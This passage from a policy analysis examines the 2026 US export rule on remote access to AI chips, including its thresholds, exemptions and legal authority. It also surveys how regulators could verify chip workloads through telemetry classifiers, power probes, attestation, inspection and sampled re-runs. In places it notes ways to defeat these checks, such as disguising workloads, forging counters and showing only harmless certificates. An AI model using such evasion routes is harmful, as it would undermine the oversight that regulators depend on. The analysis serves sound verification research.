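Chipmakers had already begun to apply a version of this test. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that Nvidia told data-centre operators earlier in November that 51 per cent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies. But "business" might mean revenue rather than compute, in which case a Chinese tenant on a discounted long-term contract could use most of an operator's chips while providing less than half of its revenue.

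It is also unclear how to measure "total compute", because BIS's phrase includes both that term and "computing capacity". Suppose a Chinese tenant uses 4,900 chips on the large site, other customers use 4,000, and 1,100 are idle. The tenant has 49 per cent of the capacity but does about 55 per cent of the computing, if all the busy chips have similar utilisation.

The recommender exemption is in the new section but not in the older section 744.23. A Chinese retailer that used 60 per cent of a site purely to recommend products might therefore avoid the newer test but still need a licence under the older one. That would be strange, given BIS's view that recommenders aren't a threat, and the agency could fix it by adding the exemption to the older section.

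### Capacity rented for part of a day

Neither test is easy to apply to chips whose customers change every few hours. TPP measures a chip's capacity and does not account for how long a customer uses it. The trigger is "access" to more than 12 million aggregate TPP, with no minimum number of hours.

Suppose a Chinese company rents 1,000 chips on the example cluster for eight hours each night. It has access to 15.8 million TPP during those hours, or 5.3 million averaged over the whole day. Under the trigger's wording, the higher figure seems to apply, because the data centre is providing access to more than 12 million TPP while the company has the chips. On that reading, each evening's handover is also a change to a restricted use, although one licence could presumably cover the whole arrangement.

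Because the rule counts peak capacity, a company above the threshold may have access to much less total computation than one below it. A company that rents 758 H100s for one hour is above the threshold, though at 40 per cent utilisation it could perform only about 1.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, a tiny amount compared with a large training run. At the same utilisation, a company that stays below the threshold by renting 700 H100s all year could perform 8.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about 8,000 times as much.

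An average would track the amount of computation better, but BIS would have to choose a period. With a daily average, a company could rent 2,200 chips for eight hours a night and stay below the limit. With a yearly average, it could rent more than 9,000 chips for a month, and might finish a large training run before anyone had calculated the average.

A related problem can arise when a cloud contract lets a customer use up to 2,000 H100s on demand but the customer normally uses 500. The word "access" suggests counting all 2,000, which is almost 32 million TPP, although the customer normally uses 8 million. The simplest solution for an operator is probably to set a limit in the scheduler so that covered companies never hold more than 757 H100s at once. This is easy to enforce on one cluster, and the operator needs to know which customers are covered but needs no information about workloads.

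The older test has the same gap. A tenant that used 60 per cent of a site's chips for eight hours each night and none the rest of the time would use 20 per cent of the site's daily chip-hours. It would be the primary user at midnight, but probably not if use were measured over the month.

### Whether BIS had the authority

The main legal dispute is whether export law covers a service. In January 2009 BIS advised that providing computing power through a grid or cloud was not subject to its regulations, and it repeated this in 2014. As WilmerHale explains, the agency reasoned that a company selling computing power doesn't send its customer any goods, software or technology. When a customer rents an H100, the chip stays in the data center and the customer receives the results of the calculations.

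BIS could accept all of that and still defend the new rule, because the advice concerned what the customer receives, whereas section 744.24 regulates the chip and the person who supplies or operates it. BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls", since American law already required a licence to export the same chips for companies from listed countries. Legal 500's analysis of 20 November concludes that the rule narrows the earlier advice considerably but doesn't completely overturn it. A Chinese company can still rent a small number of chips under section 744.24.

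The argument is strongest when an exporter sells new chips to a data centre that it knows will serve a covered company, because export controls have often depended on what a buyer intends to do with the goods. The argument is weaker when a foreign operator takes on a new customer for chips it already owns. In that case only a service begins, and BIS has to call that a transfer of the chip. WilmerHale describes this as an apparent expansion of BIS's authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the regulations.

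Opponents can also point to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would expand the statute to cover remote access through cloud services. BIS supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the change, and Congress has not passed it. That is awkward for the agency but doesn't settle whether the current statute already covers remote access, because an agency may want clearer powers to avoid a lawsuit even if it believes it already has them.

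Congress could settle much of the dispute by passing the bill, and some members already support the rule. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed it in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as an important step against a loophole that China had exploited for years.

### Were the earlier services already unlawful?

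BIS also said that some remote access was already unlawful before the new rule. In its view, the 2023 control "is not, and has never been" limited to cases in which a company from a listed country received or directly used the exported chips. It read the phrase "for an entity" as also covering chips sent to another country for such a company's primary remote use. BIS told companies that had broken this requirement to submit a voluntary self-disclosure, a report in which a company admits a violation.

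Many companies had understood the law differently. National Law Review points out that the 2023 rule didn't expressly mention computing services. The 2009 and 2014 advice was still available, and in 2025 BIS said it would not enforce controls on AI models that would have limited such services to China. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about earlier data centres "significant but contestable". A court might well doubt that a company could have known in 2024 about a 50 per cent test that BIS published in 2026.

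The claim doesn't cover every earlier service. According to BIS, a Chinese tenant with 49 per cent of a data centre was not the primary user, so the arrangement would have been lawful unless the tenant had also bought the chips or the supplier had broken some other rule. The same arrangement with a 60 per cent tenant would have been unlawful since 2023.

An operator whose data centre has more than 12 million TPP and a 60 per cent Chinese tenant must apply for a licence by 17 February to continue, but its application would have to describe a service that BIS says was already unlawful. If it doesn't apply, it risks losing access to new chips. An operator with a 49 per cent Chinese tenant can apply without making the same admission.

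The lawyers' accounts published up to 1 December 2026 mention no lawsuit against the rule or amendment to it. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the 12 million threshold and the method of adding up linked sites.

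## Verifying what the machines are running

BIS's exemption for recommender systems, like any rule about training, works only if somebody can find out what a data centre's chips are doing. Workloads that look identical to someone in the machine room place different demands on a chip, which affect its power draw, memory use and network traffic. Engineers call readings of this kind telemetry. Workload classification means using telemetry or physical measurements to infer the kind of workload without reading the customer's code or data.

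Researchers had already shown that this works when nobody has a reason to cheat. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. Two experiments in 2026 tested the method with simpler instruments and a wider range of workloads.

### Why training leaves different traces

A training run repeats the same step many thousands of times. Each step starts with a forward pass, which inference also needs. Training then adds a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and an update, in which a program called the optimiser changes the parameters.

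The weight update in each training step is short but distinctive. The chip moves a lot of data in and out of memory but does little arithmetic with it, so the cores spend much of the time waiting and the power draw dips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that the update made training stand out more than any other part of the step.

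Training also uses memory differently from serving a chatbot. The chip must keep intermediate results from the forward pass until the backward pass has used them, and the optimiser usually stores extra numbers for each parameter. Memory use therefore tends to climb at the start of a run and then level off. A chatbot service needs memory for the model and for the conversations in progress, so its memory use depends more on how many people are talking to it.

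When many chips train one model, they must combine their adjustments to it, which produces regular bursts of network traffic. But separate copies of a finished model can answer different users without exchanging data.

A single average reading is not enough to identify training. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran 286 non-training workloads on an H100 and calculated how much arithmetic each did per byte moved. For 101 of them (35 per cent), the result fell within the range for training. Language models came especially close while processing a prompt, because they handle all its tokens together, but looked quite different while generating an answer, which they do one token at a time. A useful classifier therefore has to look at how the readings change over time.

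### Nine counters read once a second

In their main experiment, Rahman and Tajdari used nine counters that NVIDIA has built into its GPUs for about a decade. The counters measure how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over the chip's connection to the rest of the server. Reading all nine once a second did not measurably slow the workload.

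The experiments consisted of 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, and took about 117 GPU-hours in total. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and the other 185 included scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining, video processing and idle chips. The trained models ranged from small image classifiers to language models with 70 billion parameters.

The researchers divided the readings into overlapping 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, such as the average power draw and how regularly it rose and fell. They then classified each window with a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote. They kept all the windows from each run together in either the training data or the test data, so that the classifier couldn't score well by recognising runs from the training data.

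| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all windows classified correctly | 98.21 per cent |
| Recall: share of training windows that the classifier flagged | 98.90 per cent |
| False-positive rate: share of other windows that it flagged | 3.06 per cent |
| Precision: share of flagged windows that really were training | 97.39 per cent |

Five-second windows gave almost the same accuracy, 98.15 per cent, so a provider could detect the night shift in the example cluster soon after it began.

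The classifier also worked on unfamiliar hardware. When the researchers trained it without one GPU model and then tested it on that model, accuracy was 100 per cent for eight of the nine models. For the B200, the paper gives 99.4 per cent in one place and 99.8 per cent in another. These results are better than the overall figure of 98.2 per cent, which suggests that the tests used different mixes of workloads. They are good evidence that the method carries over between chips, but they don't show that it is nearly error-free. A classifier trained on only one consumer GPU did much worse on data-centre chips, often classifying fewer than half the windows correctly.

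In a shared facility, unfamiliar programs are probably a bigger problem than unfamiliar chips, because customers write their own programs. Rahman and Tajdari tested accuracy on unfamiliar programs by leaving out one ordinary workload at a time. Accuracy on the omitted workload averaged 97.6 per cent.

The experiment used no more than eight GPUs in one server, so it doesn't show how the method performs on a run across thousands. The researchers expect large runs to be easier to recognise because the chips communicate so much. They say their classifier detected the traffic on the direct links between GPUs, but none of the nine counters measures those links, so it presumably relied on indirect effects. They tested only NVIDIA chips released since 2020.

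The tests didn't include inference services with many simultaneous users, which is a more serious gap for shared facilities. Services for live users made up more than half the workload in Alibaba's fleet, so the false-positive rate for the most common work in such a data centre is unknown.

### A current probe on the power cable

Another weakness of the nine counters is that software reads them. A cloud company can usually trust its own software to monitor a tenant, but a regulator has less reason to trust readings from a developer that owns its own machines. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore measured a chip from outside.

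A probe clamped around the power cable of one H200, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, took about 10 million readings per second for five seconds at a time. The probe senses changes in the current by the magnetic field they create, so nobody has to cut the cable or install anything on the computer.

The researchers used 17 openly available language models with between 4 billion and 21 billion parameters. They recorded each model during inference and three kinds of training, and also recorded 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip. Ten recordings of each gave 930 genuine traces, of which 510 were training, 170 inference and 250 non-AI.

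A random forest sorted the traces into these three classes with 96.6 per cent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. A classifier that labelled every trace "training" would have scored 54.8 per cent. The macro-F1 score, which gives the three classes equal weight and penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.955 out of 1.

Such a fast probe may not be necessary. Nearly all the useful information was at frequencies below 20 kilohertz, and accuracy was still 94.6 per cent when the researchers reduced the data to about 38,000 readings per second. That is close to the rate of an ordinary digital audio recording, so a practical sensor might be cheap.

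The experiments covered only one chip, so nobody knows whether a classifier trained on it would work on another. Each workload also ran alone and continuously, and every training trace contained at least one complete parameter update. A large run can go longer than five seconds between updates, so a monitor might need longer recordings.

The inference traces covered only the reading of prompts. Rahman and Tajdari's results suggest that this is the part of inference most like training, which made the test harder in one respect. But writing an answer might be confused with training in a different way, because it depends heavily on memory speed, as training's parameter update does. A trial on a real chatbot service would show whether this matters.

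A regulator would need physical access to install the probes and probably a continuous presence to protect them. The example cluster would need 10,000 probes for complete coverage. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that one sensor per rack might be enough if the regulator accepts larger errors. In a shared facility, though, a rack may contain several tenants' jobs, and the sensor would record their combined current.

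In both experiments, deliberate disguise lowered the rate at which the classifiers detected training.

### Why most flags could be wrong

Even at 98 per cent accuracy, how far a regulator can trust a flag depends on how common undeclared training is.

Suppose a data centre declares that none of its 10,000 chips are training, when 100 are. A regulator classifies one 30-second window from each chip. At Rahman and Tajdari's rates, the classifier would flag 98.9 per cent of the 100, or about 99 chips. It would also flag 3.06 per cent of the other 9,900, or about 303 chips. Only about a quarter of the 402 flagged chips would be training.

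In the experiment, 97 per cent of flags were correct because a majority of the runs were training. The same classifier gives very different results as the number of training chips changes:

| Chips training, out of 10,000 | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 306 | 3 per cent |
| 100 | 99 | 303 | 25 per cent |
| 1,000 | 989 | 275 | 78 per cent |
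| 5,000 | 4,945 | 153 | 97 per cent |

A flag should therefore start an inquiry, not lead directly to a fine or a shutdown. The inquiry could begin with the scheduler's records and the customer's declaration, which are easy to check. The Scher draft treaty would have operators switch off machines whose activity inspectors can't verify. If every flag led to a shutdown, operators would switch off three harmless chips for every one that was training.

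A regulator can't solve the problem just by taking more readings, because readings from the same chip usually come from the same job, so their errors are not independent. A simulation that resembles training in one reading will probably still resemble it a minute later. If errors were independent, requiring three flags in a row would leave less than one wrongly flagged chip on average, while still catching about 97 of the 100 that were training.

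A 3 per cent false-positive rate could mean that every harmless job looks suspicious 3 per cent of the time, or that 3 per cent of harmless jobs always look suspicious. Taking more readings of each job helps only with the first kind of error, and the overall rate doesn't show how many errors are of that kind.

Chips that work on the same job are also likely to get the same wrong label. If the university's simulation looked like training, the classifier might flag all 1,000 chips running it. One conversation with the university could explain all of those flags, so a regulator should group flags by job before deciding how many inquiries to open.

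The regulator can also adjust how suspicious a window must look before the classifier flags it. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator searching for hidden training to accept more false alarms than would a cloud company that doesn't want to annoy its customers. The law would have to specify who chooses the setting, because a cloud company could otherwise choose one that rarely flags anything.

### Legal categories and measurable ones

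Even a perfect classifier would provide only part of the information needed to apply most laws. The two experiments concern what one chip was doing for a few seconds, but legal duties usually depend on the customer, the model or the purpose.

| Legal question | What classification contributes | What else a regulator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Is this chip training a model? | A probable answer for each window | Job records and the customer's declaration |
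| Did the whole run exceed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP? | The hours in which chips appeared to be training | Evidence of which chips trained the same model, here and elsewhere, and a count of their operations |
| Does the customer have its headquarters in a listed country? | Nothing | Contracts and ownership records |
| Does the model recommend products or generate text? | Nothing that either experiment tested | The model, its code or its outputs |
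| Will this inference job produce training data? | Nothing | The developer's records of how it used the outputs |

Reinforcement learning complicates the first row. In a job like Reflection's, a classifier that examined each chip separately would probably label most of the chips as inference, even if the law counted their work as training. Someone would have to establish that those chips belonged to the same job as the chips that updated the model, perhaps from the traffic between the two groups.

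Workload classification can also group small jobs with large ones. A student who fine-tunes a model for an hour and a company that trains one for months would both get the label "training". Baker and colleagues accept that classification can be useful, but consider it "too coarse-grained" to verify compliance by itself.

To check the exemption in section 744.24, BIS would need a classifier that can separate types of model. Distinguishing training from inference would help little, because a company can train or run both recommenders and language models. Rahman and Tajdari cite a system called WAVE that distinguishes families of inference workload with 87 to 93 per cent accuracy. However, it uses a debugging tool that makes the workload take at least 13 times as long, which is too slow for a shopping app.

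Even if telemetry did reveal a language model inside a recommender, BIS would still have to decide whether the exemption allowed it.

Sharing a chip also makes verification harder. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that dividing a GPU between users or virtual machines hides some of the detailed readings and makes it harder to attribute activity to a particular user. A probe on the power cable would have the same problem, because all the users' jobs draw current through it.

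### Making the readings trustworthy

Attestation could help where a regulator doesn't trust whoever controls the machines. A chip signs a statement about its own state, or about what it has run, with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the statement came from that chip and that nobody has changed the statement since.

Rahman and Tajdari specify three guarantees that their method would need if the owner of the hardware were under suspicion:

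- The monitoring program reads the counters from a source that the owner can't alter.
- The hardware signs each set of readings and includes proof that they are recent, so the owner can't substitute old ones.
- The machine checks the monitoring program before starting it, so the owner can't install a more lenient version.

Ansari explains that an NVIDIA H100 chip can already sign a report about the firmware it is running. But this shows only that the chip started up in an approved state. According to Monfared and colleagues, the H100 has no sealed log of how its owner uses it, and someone with enough control over the host computer can reset or forge its counters. They add that researchers have broken NVIDIA's confidential-computing protections at low cost, and that NVIDIA does not claim to resist advanced physical attacks. Ansari's April 2026 review concludes that attestation of AI workloads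 still needs research and development.

Baker and colleagues describe a more ambitious version, in which the chip would sign a certificate stating that particular code and data had produced a particular model. Developers have built and published a limited form of this. A regulator would also need assurance that the chip issued a certificate for every job, because an owner could otherwise show certificates only for the harmless ones. Secure hardware might provide that assurance, as it might for the FLOP counting that Petrie and Aarne propose. But flaws in a chip's design usually cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

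Monfared and colleagues tested a method that doesn't require trusting the chip or the host computer. A regulator sends the chip a calculation that should take a known time. If the chip is busy with another job, the answer arrives late. A late answer could reveal that a supposedly idle chip was working, but not what it was working on. The test calculations also use electricity and compete with customers' jobs, so a commercial data centre could not run them all the time.

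These measures matter most when a developer runs its own data centre. If the example cluster's owner is independent and has no reason to protect its tenants, it can read the counters from its own host software. Ansari rates classification as deployable now in cooperative settings like this. His review predates both experiments, but neither tested a working commercial cluster, so the rating still looks about right.

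### Inspection and the unexplained remainder

Regulators can inspect data centres without waiting for new technology. Seven of the eight sets of treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include on-site inspectors. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that physical access can often make up for technical tools that don't exist yet. Inspectors can count chips, trace cables, seal sensors and compare job records with electricity bills.

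Talking to staff can also reveal what the machines are running, because hiding a large project requires many people to keep quiet. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes among the methods that need the least preparation. OpenAI credited 287 of its own people with contributing to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 with contributing to Gemini. But the number who know about a violation could be much smaller, and may shrink further as AI does more of the engineering.

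An inspector can't be present for every change of use. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest that a data centre keep a register of what its chips do. The regulator would verify as many entries as it could, then work out whether the unverified chip-hours were enough for a prohibited run.

The example cluster provides 87.6 million chip-hours a year. At 40 per cent utilisation, a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, or 8 per cent of the total. Once the regulator had verified more than 92 per cent of the register, the remainder would be too small for such a run. The run could take half as many chip-hours with 8-bit numbers, so the regulator would need to verify 96 per cent. These figures also assume that the developer didn't combine unexplained hours from several sites.

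Scher and Thiergart describe another way to make inspection easier, by limiting the network connections of machines that are supposed to do only inference. In a conventional training run, chips exchange adjustments to the model's parameters at every update. For a model with 100 billion parameters, these adjustments take up about 200 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers, while a page of generated text takes up a few kilobytes. A slow external connection could therefore be enough to serve text but not to take part efficiently in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to everything else.

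They think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing equipment, and an inspector could check the connection without seeing any code. But the example cluster's 1,000 serving chips could no longer join the other 6,000 for training at night, so the owner would lose some of the flexibility that makes a shared facility profitable. The limit would also become less reliable if developers found ways to train with much less communication between chips.

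### Re-running samples of declared work

A regulator can also test a declaration by repeating part of the work. For training, the developer would save copies of the model at intervals, along with the code and a record of the data. The regulator would choose some intervals at random, rerun the training from the saved copy at the start of each, and check whether the declared data and code produce the next saved copy.

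The regulator would not have to repeat much. If a fraction *p* of the records are false and it checks *k* records at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that if 0.1 per cent of records were false, 3,200 checks would find at least one of them with 96 per cent confidence. If the share were 1 per cent, as with the 100 chips in 10,000, about 300 checks would give 95 per cent confidence. The number of checks doesn't depend on the size of the data centre. The calculation assumes that a check always exposes a false record, which is difficult to guarantee.

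Running the same workload twice doesn't always produce identical results, even when the operator is honest. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant figures, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,010. GPUs may add numbers in a different order each time, and a tiny difference can change which word a language model produces.

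Researchers have made progress on this for inference. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that replays short sections of generated text with a fixed order of operations and releases them only after they pass the check. *DiFR* (2025) compares each token with what a trusted copy of the model would have produced using the same random seed, allowing for small differences. It could distinguish the declared model from a version compressed to 4-bit numbers almost perfectly within 300 tokens. The software released for it works with vLLM, a common program for serving language models.

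Checks on training are less advanced. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to fake records of work it never did, and that regulators would need further tests to detect this. Ansari considers such proofs of training to be still at the research stage. The regulator also needs a place to run the checks. Two rival countries would want a small cluster that both trust not to leak their models, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". For a domestic regulator, a supervised room at the developer's site might be enough.

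Re-running declared jobs can't reveal a job that the developer left out. Cankaya and colleagues propose closing part of this gap by recording a fingerprint, or hash, of all the data that enters or leaves a data centre. The operator would keep the data, and the regulator would keep only the hashes. If the regulator later questioned a hash, the operator would have to produce the matching data and show that declared work accounted for it. This would make it harder to get the results of an undeclared job out of the data centre unnoticed, though it wouldn't stop someone from running one.

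The system is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. A full system would also need physical monitoring of the building and a lot of storage, and the operator would have to keep users' prompts for as long as the regulator might ask for them.

Sampling is probably more useful than classification for checking BIS's recommender exemption. The shopping company could declare its model and let an inspector re-run a random selection of requests in a secure room to see whether the model only ranked products or also wrote text. To establish that the company used the system "exclusively" for recommendations, BIS would also need to account for the remaining chip-hours, since the company could have trained something else at night.
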